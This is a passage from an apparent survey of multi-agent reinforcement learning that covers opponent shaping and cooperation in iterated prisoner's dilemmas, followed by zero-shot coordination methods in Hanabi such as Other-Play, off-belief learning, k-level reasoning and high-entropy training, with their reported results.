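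A2C fits the account less well. Its exploiter earned about 1.25, but its irregular play suggests that it had found a complicated weakness in the frozen agent rather than ordinary extortion. In the third step, pairs of A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but with some seeds they later returned to defection. The mechanism therefore seems to depend on what kind of exploitation the agents learn and how stable their training is.

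### A scalable path?

Weis and colleagues conclude that standard reinforcement learning with varied co-players offers "a scalable path to learning cooperative behaviors". They reason that large language models already learn in context and train on varied data. The method is simpler than COALA-PG because it needs no separate class of naive learners and no special gradient. But the experiments used networks with only 128 hidden units, in one two-player game with two actions.

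The random policies are the hardest part to scale. Five random numbers give a policy that often responds to its co-player's actions. In CleanUp-lite, an agent with a randomly weighted network would mostly wander about, and other agents would gain little by adapting to it. Developers would need another source of varied co-players, some of which reward cooperation. The paper's theory does not help find one, because it proves that PPI training has equilibria under certain conditions but not that agents cooperate in them.

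Evidence from language models covers only parts of the argument. When Piche and colleagues trained models by ordinary reinforcement learning, the models became greedy, but each model trained with copies of itself, so the setup resembles the experiment without random policies. Garcia Segura and colleagues always paired their shaper with a naive learner, so their experiments do not reach the step in which two extortioners meet.

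The naive learners that get exploited in the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues are full participants, so an owner of one would have good reason to replace it with a learning-aware agent. If every owner did so before extortion had developed, the group would defect. Cooperation might survive a later switch, since agents that had already learned extortion went on to cooperate with no naive learners present. Random policies avoid this problem because they exist only in training and nobody loses when they do badly.

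### Attempts to reproduce the results

The only independent test of COALA-PG here did not reproduce its main result. No code has been released, so Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, rebuilt the method from the original paper's description. Their version easily passed the test of shaping naive learners, with returns of about 1.4 against a pass mark of 0.4. It did not reproduce cooperation in the mixed group, scoring 0.035 against a pass mark of 0.5, and it failed again with the original number of optimiser steps. The reconstruction may be at fault, but the result suggests that cooperation between networks in mixed groups depends on details that the original paper does not make clear.

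Lee and colleagues also entered the version trained only on naive learners in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, where it came last of nine. This result provides little evidence about mixed training, and the tournament used longer trials than the agent had trained on.

The results of their own method, DUOS, are consistent with the theory but are weak evidence for it. DUOS trains a network to produce an agent's policy updates by playing against copies of itself, naive learners and fixed policies. By the end of a trial in the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in only 16.4%. Two DUOS agents cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds, and agents from different training runs did about as well. However, in games between copies, training credits each agent with the average of both players' returns, which rewards cooperation directly.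 A variant trained only against copies also learned to cooperate, so the naive learners were not essential.

### Cooperation without learning awareness

A mixture of learners can also produce cooperation when none of them is learning-aware. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish gradient learners, each updating its policy against the whole population at once. Each policy was two probabilities, p of cooperating after the co-player cooperates and q of cooperating after the co-player defects. As with the payoffs above, cooperating gives the co-player twice what the cooperator gives up.

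The population ended in constant defection when all agents learned at the same speed, but reached generous tit-for-tat when their learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39. This strategy always answers cooperation with cooperation, and here it forgave about half of all defections. Payoffs were close to those of full cooperation.

The difference arises early. At first nearly everyone gains by defecting, and q falls almost to zero. Fast learners also lose most of their p, but some slow learners still have a high p by then. Cooperating is better than defecting against a co-player whose p exceeds its q by more than ½, the same threshold that makes extortion effective. If enough such agents remain, every agent's gradient eventually turns towards reciprocity. A uniform population that was given varied learning rates only after q had collapsed still ended in defection.

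These agents can cooperate without looking ahead or extorting each other. However, the model assumes very simple policies and exact gradients against every other agent, and results were mixed with only 10 agents. Small random changes to the updates also led a large population with equal learning rates to cooperate, but an isolated pair still ended up in mutual defection. The failure of two gradient learners to cooperate may therefore be a poor guide to how large groups behave.

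## Other-Play in Hanabi: coordinating without arbitrary conventions

Agents that share one reward can still fail to coordinate if they learned different conventions in separate training runs. Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, which changes self-play so that agents cannot rely on arbitrary conventions.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination explains the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn points only if they pull the same one. If every lever is worth 1 point, the strangers can only choose at random, for an average of 0.1. If one lever is worth only 0.9, choosing at random among the other nine earns an average of 1/9, or about 0.11. But the 0.9 lever is the only one that both strangers can single out, and if both pull it, they earn 0.9, compared with an average of 0.1 when all ten levers were identical.

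Self-play never finds this solution, because two agents that train together can settle on one of the better levers and get a reward of 1. In the experiments, self-play agents did this and then failed with partners from other runs. Other-Play agents pulled the 0.9 lever and got that reward with any partner trained the same way.

The odd lever is a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way, since a partner trained by self-play will never pull it. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that an agent trained to work with a group of self-play agents would choose at random among the nine better levers. The game also assumes that the levers have no names or positions that both players know. People who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place can rely on famous landmarks, but zero-shot coordination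 excludes such clues.

### Symmetries and the Other-Play objective

A symmetry of a shared-reward game is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. More exactly, it is a one-to-one mapping φ of the states, actions and observations onto themselves for which

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a)

Here P is the probability that the players' actions a lead from state s to state s′, R is the reward, and O is the probability of observation o. In the lever game, the symmetries are the reshufflings of the nine equal levers, all of which leave the 0.9 lever in place. If a robot has to reach the centre of a room, flipping the map top to bottom is a symmetry as long as "up" and "down" are also swapped.

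A symmetry also turns a policy π into a relabelled policy φ(π). For example, "pull lever 3" may become "pull lever 7". Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the return when the two agents' policies meet. Other-Play maximises

J_OP(π) = average over all φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Each agent therefore trains with a partner that uses a randomly relabelled version of its policy. If both agents learn to pull lever 3, they score 1 in self-play but average only 1/9 with relabelling, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. If both learn to pull the odd lever, they score 0.9 with or without relabelling.

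The formula relabels only one of the two policies. Hu and colleagues prove that the result is the same if each player independently draws its own relabelling:

1. Relabelling both policies in the same way cannot change the return, because the game stays the same. So J(π¹, φ₂(π²)) = J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁φ₂(π²)) for any symmetries φ₁ and φ₂, where φ₁φ₂ means applying φ₂ and then φ₁.
2. If φ₁ is fixed and φ₂ runs through all the symmetries, the combination φ₁φ₂ also runs through all of them, once each. A random φ₂ therefore makes φ₁φ₂ equally random, whatever φ₁ is.
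3. In the average, φ₂ can therefore replace φ₁φ₂, which leaves the average of J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²)).

This average is also the score two strangers can expect. Without shared labels, a training method cannot prefer π to φ(π), so it must produce every relabelled version equally often. Hu and colleagues conclude that the best method maximises J_OP, and that a designer whose partner uses Other-Play can do no better than use it too. Their argument assumes that J_OP has only one best policy, apart from its relabelled versions, but this later turned out to be false for some games.

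### Shuffling the colours

Swapping the five card colours doesn't change the game of Hanabi, which gives it 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 symmetries. The ranks are not interchangeable, because every stack has to start with a 1. During training, Other-Play randomly shuffles the colours for each agent separately at the start of every game. Each agent sees the cards and gives hints in its own colours, and the program translates between them. The rest of training is ordinary self-play, so the method works with any self-play algorithm.

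Suppose two agents start using a red hint to mean "play your second card". With the colours shuffled, the receiver is equally likely to see the hint as any of the five colours, so this convention works only one time in five. Rank hints and card positions look the same to both agents, so conventions about them can still develop.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best learning method for Hanabi. They also tested a version with an auxiliary task, predicting whether each of the agent's own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. They trained 12 models for each method, using four network designs with three random seeds each, and had every pair play 10,000 games, scored out of 25.

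| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 with almost no loss in self-play. The auxiliary task alone did slightly better, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. But that task is specific to Hanabi, and adding Other-Play to it gained more than 4 further points.

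The agents' habits help explain the scores. One SAD agent used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card in the partner's hand, while an agent from another run took the same hint as a signal to play the second card. With Other-Play, agents mostly used colour hints to tell a partner to keep a card, or to clarify what a later rank hint referred to. Experienced human players rarely use colour hints this way, but the practice is easy to understand.

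Some arbitrary conventions survived Other-Play. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so shuffling them does not change it. Other-Play models with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but larger networks learned more varied strategies and did worse in cross-play.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, got the opposite result. They trained ten Hanabi models for each method, and Other-Play lowered the cross-play score with all three learning algorithms. For SAD, it fell from 14.12 to 11.35. The standard errors are around 1 point, so each fall is uncertain by itself, but all three go in the same direction. Replacing a fifth of the partner's moves with random ones late in training raised the score with all three algorithms.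 Their SAD models differed only in random seed and already scored 14.12 without Other-Play, compared with 2.52 for Hu and colleagues' models, so Other-Play had less to correct. Its benefit in Hanabi therefore seems to depend on the learning algorithm and on how much the runs differ.

### Games with people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a published self-play bot, in random order and without being told anything about either. Some Hanabi decks are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with each bot.

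| | Other-Play bot | Self-play bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games lost early through three wrong plays | 45% | 85% |
| Decks with the higher score (2 ties) | 15 | 3 |

A difference this large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), even with only 20 decks. But the scores are higher than they would be under the usual rules, because players kept their points after a third wrong play. Normally such a game scores 0, as 9 of the 20 games with the Other-Play bot would have. A hand-written program designed to play with people had averaged about 15 points in 2017, so Other-Play roughly matched it without any human data. The self-play bot came from an earlier project with a different training setup, so comparing the two bots does not isolate the effect of Other-Play. Each person also played only one game with each bot, so the results give little evidence of how people would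 do once they got used to the bots.

The trial also raises doubts about cross-play as a substitute for tests with people. The self-play bot scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, almost as much as Other-Play agents typically score with each other, but less than half as much with people. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained two groups of four agents, and agents from different groups scored about 20 together. The groups used colour hints differently, but gave so few that this hardly affected the score. Hu and colleagues found these agents hard to play with. A high cross-play score therefore does not guarantee that people will understand the agent, although a low score is still a bad sign.

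### When two optimal policies clash

Treutlein and colleagues made the assumption about labels precise by defining the label-free coordination game. Each designer gets a copy of the same game with its own random labels for the players, states, actions and observations. The designer trains a full set of policies on this copy and keeps one. The kept policies are then translated back to the original labels so the agents can play together. The goal is to find one training method to recommend to all the designers. Other-Play can fail here because its objective may have several best policies that do not work together.

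Their simplest example has two levers and two rounds. The players get 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. They cannot tell the levers apart, so in the first round they can only choose at random, for an average of 0. What they can do next depends on the result:

- If they chose different levers, they are no better off. One would have to switch while the other stays, but they have no way to decide who, because the players are interchangeable too. They choose at random again, for an average of 0.
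- If they chose the same lever, they now share a reference point. Both can repeat their choice or both can switch to the other lever, and either way they get 1 point.

The first round succeeds half the time, so two players average 0.5 over the whole game if they both repeat or both switch. If one repeats and the other switches, they lose a point exactly when they could have gained one.

| | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
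|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Agent switches | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Relabelling the levers doesn't turn one policy into the other, because a player who repeats still repeats after the labels are swapped. Both policies get the highest possible Other-Play score, so the training method doesn't favor either. The 320 training runs split almost evenly between the two policies. When paired, agents from different runs averaged −0.03, about the same as playing at random.

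The problem disappears with ten levers, because players who want to switch after a success would have nine levers to choose from. Repeating is then the only way to be sure of choosing the same lever. With two levers, most people would probably repeat as well, but Other-Play does not take into account which choice people find natural.

Hanabi may have the same problem on a larger scale. SAD with Other-Play scores over 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest that part of this gap comes from the method rather than from imperfect training. The agent that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card" fits this explanation.

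### Breaking the tie

Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is for every designer to train several Other-Play policies and choose between them by the same rule:

1. Each designer trains K policies with Other-Play and records many games played by each.
2. The designer rewrites the games without labels. The first lever to appear becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and so on. A successful player who repeats then produces "0, 0", and one who switches produces "0, 1".
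3. A neural network with random weights converts each rewritten game into a number. All designers use the same random seed, so they all have the same network.
4. The designer keeps the policy with the highest average number.

The network's numbers are arbitrary, but they rank the policies in the same order for everyone. In the two-lever game, the average score between separate runs rose from −0.03 with one candidate policy to 0.14 with two, 0.48 with four and 0.50 with eight, because with more candidates both designers are more likely to have one of the preferred kind. Treutlein and colleagues prove that, with a suitable tie-breaking rule, this method is optimal in the label-free game and no designer gains by abandoning it alone.

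They still reject it as a solution to zero-shot coordination because the shared random seed is itself an arbitrary convention, which the problem was supposed to exclude. Only 4 of the 20 seeds they tried led to the natural policy of repeating a successful choice. A rule that favours simple policies would be easier to defend, but designers may disagree about what is simple.

In some games, Other-Play finds only policies that are not sensible. Treutlein and colleagues changed the two-lever game so that one player has an extra task in a third round. The players are no longer interchangeable, so after a failed first round they can use a rule such as "the player with the extra task stays and the other switches". But the opposite rule works just as well, and the extra task is irrelevant to who should switch. Separate Other-Play runs settled on four incompatible policies, and players from different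 runs averaged 0.90 out of a possible 2. If players instead chose at random after a failure and repeated their choice after a success, they would average 1.5. Other-Play never learns this policy because it scores lower in training, so tie-breaking cannot select it.

Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose a different version of the problem, in which designers are allowed to agree on the general idea of a training method but not on code, settings or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

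Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested Other-Play in roughly this way on Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They trained 22 versions of Other-Play with eight seeds each, varying details such as network type, starting weights and learning-rate schedule. After they removed 11 versions that played badly even with their own partners, agents averaged 4.89 with agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions, so differences in code did little or no additional harm in this game. However, one team wrote all the versions, so the experiment doesn't test how differently separate teams would interpret the same description.

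### Learning the symmetries

Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries before training starts. The list is obvious for Hanabi, but finding all the symmetries of a large game can take too much computation, and a designer may miss some. In a newer version of Overcooked, agents trained with relabelled ingredients still formed conventions about positions in the kitchen, according to Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. (Training with unusually random behaviour is another way to get symmetric policies, and it needs no list.)

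In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) have agents learn relabellings from experience and use a broader definition of symmetry. An ordinary symmetry must leave every rule of the game unchanged, while an expected return symmetry only has to turn each of the best self-play policies into one that is equally good in self-play.

A small game with two actions, 0 and 1, shows the difference. If both players choose 0, they get a point immediately. If both choose 1, they get the point one step later, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Swapping the actions turns one perfect convention into the other, so it is an expected return symmetry. It is not an ordinary symmetry, because it changes when the reward arrives. Two separately trained pairs can therefore settle on different conventions, as in the a-or-b game, and ordinary Other-Play does not prevent this.

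The definition considers only policies that try every action some of the time and choose worse actions less often. Without this condition, a relabelling could do anything in situations that perfect play never reaches but strangers may.

For Hanabi, each agent learns its relabellings as follows:

1. It trains six ordinary self-play policies and freezes them.
2. It picks a random pair of the game's 20 actions to swap.
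3. It trains a neural network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies still score as high as possible with the two actions swapped.
4. After trying 64 such swaps, it keeps the 11 relabellings that preserve the score best.
5. It repeats the search with 64 new swaps. This time it favours relabellings that work in combination with the first 11 and that cancel out when applied twice, as swaps should.
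6. It trains five new policies with Other-Play, using the 11 best relabellings from the second search, and keeps the policy with the highest score.

The relabellings are only approximate. When Muglich and colleagues applied them to self-play policies not used in the search, the policies averaged 23.3, compared with about 24 for ordinary self-play policies.

They compared groups of five agents, all of which used independent PPO, a version of proximal policy optimisation in which each agent learns separately.

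| Training | Self-play | Average cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| With Other-Play, 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| With Other-Play, 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The 11 learned relabellings raised the cross-play score far more than all 120 colour symmetries did. This fits the idea that separate runs also disagree about conventions unrelated to colour. The score nearly equals the 22.07 that Hu and colleagues reached with the auxiliary task, but here the designer did not need to know anything about Hanabi. However, learning the relabellings takes a lot of computing time, since each one in the second search took more than two billion steps of play.

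The results in OvercookedV2, a revised version of Overcooked, are less convincing. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap shrank mainly because agents did much worse with the partners they had trained with, and their score with unfamiliar partners was still only just over half their self-play score.

Adding more symmetries can make an agent play worse. If the set included every relabelling of policies, an agent would have to coordinate with many bad partners and would learn to play as if its partner moved at random. Treutlein and colleagues describe a similar problem with an older game-theoretic solution by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In the ten-lever version of the two-round game, Harsanyi and Selten's theory allows the levers to trade names between rounds. Players who have just met on a lever then cannot return to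 it, so they have to choose at random again. Muglich and colleagues try to avoid the problem of too many symmetries by accepting only relabellings that turn good policies into good ones.

Their method still fails in the two-lever game. It can relabel actions and observations, but no relabelling turns "repeat after success" into "switch after success", so separate runs can still learn either rule. The learned symmetries also depend heavily on the self-play policies the agent learns them from.

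Removing arbitrary conventions can also leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. Benintendi and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents must privately pick the same card out of five. No card stands out by colour or position, so the game is like the lever game without the odd lever. Other-Play agents did no better than chance, even with their training partners.

Benintendi and colleagues' solution is to let each agent see which parts of the scene its partner's network attended to a moment earlier, and to train the agents to attend to the same objects as their partners. The agents gradually settled on one card and succeeded in 87% of games with their training partners and 82% with strangers. Without the training on shared objects, agents stayed at chance level even when they could see their partner's attention. The method also needs a program that identifies the relevant objects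 during training, and a partner that reveals its attention.

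## Off-belief learning and high-entropy training in Hanabi

Other-Play removes conventions that depend on arbitrary labels, but it doesn't remove all conventions, such as using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Two later methods, off-belief learning and high-entropy training, need no list of symmetries. Both interfere with how conventions form.

### How a hint acquires a meaning

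If a partner points out a green card in Hanabi, the card is green, whatever the partner's reasons were. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) call this grounded information in *Off-Belief Learning*. The receiver can also ask why the partner chose this hint. If the partner mostly points out green cards that are playable, the receiver benefits from playing the green cards it is shown. The partner then has a reason to give green hints only for playable cards, which makes the inference even safer. In this way, an accidental preference early in training can grow into a firm rule, and another run may start from a different preference. Rules can also build on earlier rules. Once a hint means "play this card", a player who does something else signals that the other move is more urgent.

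Off-belief learning breaks this loop with a fixed reference policy, π₀. An agent learns a new policy, π₁, assuming that π₀ made all the moves so far and that everyone will play π₁ from now on. If π₀ moves at random, the agent can't infer anything from why a partner chose a move, so it relies on the literal content of hints. It still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to use their content well.

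Write h for everything a player has seen, and B₀(s | h) for the probability of the hidden state s if π₀ had made all past moves. The value of action a is then

Q(a | h) = Σ B₀(s | h) · [reward for a in state s + expected return from playing π₁ afterwards]

and the new policy is

π₁(a | h) = exp(Q(a | h)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | h)/T)

The first sum runs over the hidden states and the second over the available actions. At a low temperature T, the agent almost always takes the best action.

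### One hint by hand

Each colour in Hanabi has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Suppose the only card played so far is the red 1, the discard pile is empty, and the receiver sees no red cards or 2s in the partner's hand. The partner now gives a red hint that touches one card. It could be any of the nine remaining red cards, and only the two red 2s are playable, so the literal chance that it is playable is 2/9, or 22%. A wrong play loses one of three lives, so a grounded player would normally wait. If the partner then hints 2s and touches the same card, the receiver knows it is a red 2 and can play it safely, but this uses two hint tokens.

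The partner could also have started with the rank. Two of the ten 2s are red, so the card would then have a 20% chance of being playable. If the green 1 were also on the table, the chance would be 40%, and the rank would be the better first hint. Hu and colleagues found that their grounded agents order their hints in roughly this way, starting with the one that makes it more likely that the receiver has a playable card.

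A receiver who knows this habit can learn more from the hint. Suppose that grounded partners give the red hint half the time when the card is playable and a tenth of the time when it isn't. The chance that the card is playable is then

(2 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.1) = 59%

Off-belief learning can be repeated in levels. The grounded policy from level 1 becomes the reference policy π₀ for training level 2, level 2 becomes the reference for level 3, and so on. Conventions return at these higher levels, but they come from the policy one level below rather than from accidents in training.

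### Learning from simulated states

A full game has too many hidden states to add up, so Hu and colleagues first train a network on games played by π₀ to predict a player's own hand, one card at a time. Each learning step for π₁ then works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action in the real game.
2. The belief network draws a hand that the agent might have, and the program sets up a copy of the game with that hand.
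3. The agent takes the same action in the copy, and its partner answers there using the current π₁.
4. The rewards from both moves, plus the estimated value of the agent's best next move in the copy, become the target for Q.

The real game continues, so the agent still practises in situations that good players reach, but it never learns from the outcome of its action in that game. Even if its real partner gives red hints only for playable cards, the hinted card is playable in 22% of the copies, so the agent does not learn to assume that a hinted card is playable.

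### What the theory guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure has exactly one result for any given π₀ and any temperature above zero. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. Beliefs depend only on π₀, which is fixed, so the values of the last move are fixed too, and so is the probability of each last move. These determine the values of the move before, and so on back to the first move. Independent runs should therefore learn the same policy and score as well with each other as with themselves.

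The proof requires a turn-based game of limited length. In the a-or-b game, both players move at once and there are no past moves to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either action. Designers can make such a game turn-based, but the order of turns they choose may affect the result.

A second theorem states that if π₀ ignores private information, π₁ approaches the best possible grounded policy as the temperature approaches zero. Random play in Hanabi nearly meets this condition. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, point out that a hint must touch at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand, and even a random hint reveals a little about it.

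Each level scores at least as well as the one before it, apart from an error that goes to zero as the temperature does. If repeating the procedure stops changing the policy, that policy is close to an equilibrium, though any given level need not be an equilibrium.

### Scores in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained each level five times and paired the agents with three unfamiliar bots. Rank Bot, one of the Other-Play agents, mainly uses rank hints, and Color Bot mainly uses colour hints. Clone Bot learned to imitate people from 240,954 two-player games on the website Board Game Arena.

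| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 averages 20.92 out of 25, which shows how far players can get in Hanabi with hardly any conventions. More than 60% of the cards it plays have a known colour and rank. Another 28% have only a known rank, but Hu and colleagues found that these cards were usually safe to play whatever their colour. Higher levels add about 3 points, and separate runs still agree almost perfectly, but the score with Rank Bot falls after level 2.

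Fukushima and colleagues tested the published agents independently. For every card an agent played, they calculated the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, and compared the average with the actual failure rate.

| Players | Expected failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
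| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

The gap is small at level 1, where agents learn to read hints almost literally, although the theory behind off-belief learning does not guarantee this. At higher levels, agents play cards that look riskier on literal information but fail less often, so they must be inferring more from their partners' choices than the literal content of the hints. Human pairs have the largest gap, but a similar gap does not mean that people and agents use the same conventions.

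### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory, also starts with a random player. Each level learns the best response to the level below. The level-1 agent therefore assumes that its partner's past and future moves are both random, whereas off-belief learning assumes this only of past moves.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can also end the game, for half a point. Self-play agents use the light, but half the runs use "on" for cats and the other half use it for dogs, so pairs of agents from different runs get either 10 or −10. With level-1 off-belief learning, Alice shows Bob the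 animal and every pair gets 5. With level-1 k-level reasoning, Alice expects Bob to choose at random even after seeing the animal, so she gains nothing by showing it to him and ends the game.

How well k-level reasoning works in Hanabi depends heavily on how the levels are trained. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) first trained five levels one at a time, for 24 hours each. Level-5 agents averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent they had trained with but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. With the unfamiliar partners, they lost all three lives in about 20% of games, compared with 0.4% with their training partner. Each level had adapted to the quirks of one fixed partner, and level-5 agents from different runs averaged only 17.17 in cross-play with each other.

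Training all five levels at once raised the cross-play score to 22.14. Every level starts out nearly random and keeps changing, so the level above has less chance to learn its quirks. Cui and colleagues then trained another agent with all the levels as partners, mostly the top two, which scored 23.29 in cross-play. It averaged 16.59 with a clone of human players, about the same as level-4 off-belief learning, although the two studies used somewhat different sets of human games. K-level reasoning is easier to apply because it does not need a simulator that can set up copies of the game in chosen states.

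### Keeping the agents random

If partners who play randomly discourage conventions, keeping the agents themselves more random during training may be enough. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) tried this with independent PPO in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*.

A policy's entropy in a given situation is −Σ p log p, summed over its action probabilities p. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. PPO normally adds a small entropy bonus, with a weight α of perhaps 0.01, to encourage exploration. Forkel and colleagues used 0.05 in Hanabi, or 0.08 with five players. After training, they had the agents always choose the most probable action.

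For a table-based policy, learning with this bonus converges to action probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). When α is large, good actions are only slightly more likely than bad ones, so a player's moves reveal little about its private information. The best action is still the most probable, so removing the randomness after training can restore good play.

The game with the cat and the dog shows how this stops a convention from forming. In the version that Forkel and colleagues use, showing the animal costs 3 points and either player can end the game for 1 point. Suppose Alice has a slight tendency to turn the light on for cats and off for dogs, making the matching signal more likely by a small fraction δ and the other less likely by the same fraction. The convention then feeds on itself as follows:

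1. When the light is on, the chance of a cat is (1 + δ)/2, so guessing "cat" is worth 10δ points to Bob and guessing "dog" is worth −10δ.
2. Bob makes each guess about 32% of the time when he has no information. He now guesses "cat" more often than "dog" by 2 × 0.32 × 10δ/α, or 6.4δ/α.
3. When Alice sees a cat, turning the light on is therefore worth an extra 10 × 6.4δ/α = 64δ/α points, which changes Alice's tendency to 64δ/α².

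The tendency grows if α is below 8 and dies out if α is higher. This matches the experiments, in which agents from different runs disagreed about the light at α = 7.9 but not at 8.1. Above the threshold, Alice's most probable action is to show Bob the animal. Once the policies are deterministic, every pair gets 7 points.

### The theorem and its counterexamples

Forkel and colleagues prove that every finite shared-reward game has such a threshold. Above it, learning reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that policy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof assumes exact gradients, infinitely small learning steps, and separate parameters for every possible history, none of which holds for a neural network. An earlier version of the paper also claimed the result for noisy gradients and steps of ordinary size, but the researchers found a mistake in that part of the proof,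 and that claim is now a conjecture.

The result also depends on the form of the entropy bonus. PPO's bonus rewards randomness in the situations the agent reaches. Some other algorithms maximise total entropy over the whole game, which also rewards an agent for reaching situations with many possible actions. If the players can reach such a situation only by both choosing the same one of two symmetric actions, a larger bonus can strengthen their incentive to agree on one.

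Even when all runs learn the same policy, that policy can be a poor one. If Alice loses 8 points instead of 3 for showing the animal, the best policy that strangers can share is still to show it, which earns 10 − 8 = 2 points. But at α = 8.1, Bob guesses correctly only about 71% of the time after seeing the animal, so Alice can expect about 6.7 points from his choice. After the 8-point penalty, showing the animal yields about −1.3 points during training, and Alice learns to end the game for 1 point instead. Below the threshold, the runs choose incompatible signals, so no value of α leads to the best shared policy.

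Another counterexample resembles the lever game. Two players get 3 points if both choose the first action or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. Strangers should choose the third. High-entropy training makes the first two equally likely and the third less likely, and the players average only 1.5. In Yokai, self-play and cross-play scores match only when α is too high for the agents to learn to play well.

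Hanabi is much more favourable. The first two columns of scores are for α = 0.01.

| Players | Self-play, low α | Cross-play, low α | Self-play, high α | Cross-play, high α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player cross-play score slightly exceeds the 24.30 that the same researchers got with six levels of off-belief learning. Reaching it took just over 40 hours per run on one graphics card, compared with more than 240 for off-belief learning.

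However, the method is also sensitive to the setting that controls how much the agents rely on a learned estimate of future rewards. Lowering this setting from 0.9 to 0.8, with α still at 0.05, reduced the cross-play score from 24.48 to 16.18, probably because errors in the estimate favoured some arbitrary conventions over others. Chance also affects the results at low entropy. Another four runs with α = 0.01 and apparently the same settings averaged 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45.

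### Testing with human-like bots

All these cross-play scores come from agents trained in the same way. To test agents with more human-like partners, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called AH2AC2. Its bots learned from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live, where players follow a written set of strategies called the H-group conventions.

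The researchers first trained networks to imitate the human moves. These clones often failed in situations that were missing from the data, and two-player clones scored zero in 11% to 18% of games with themselves. The researchers then improved them by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the cloned policy:

loss = (1 − λ) · ordinary PPO loss + λ · divergence from the clone

The two-player bots now average nearly 23 points and almost never score zero. They correctly predict 63% of human moves in games they have not seen, which is 3 to 8 percentage points below the clones' accuracy, and they give hints about as often as people do. Dizdarević and colleagues did not test them with people, and bots based on one community may not reflect how casual players behave.

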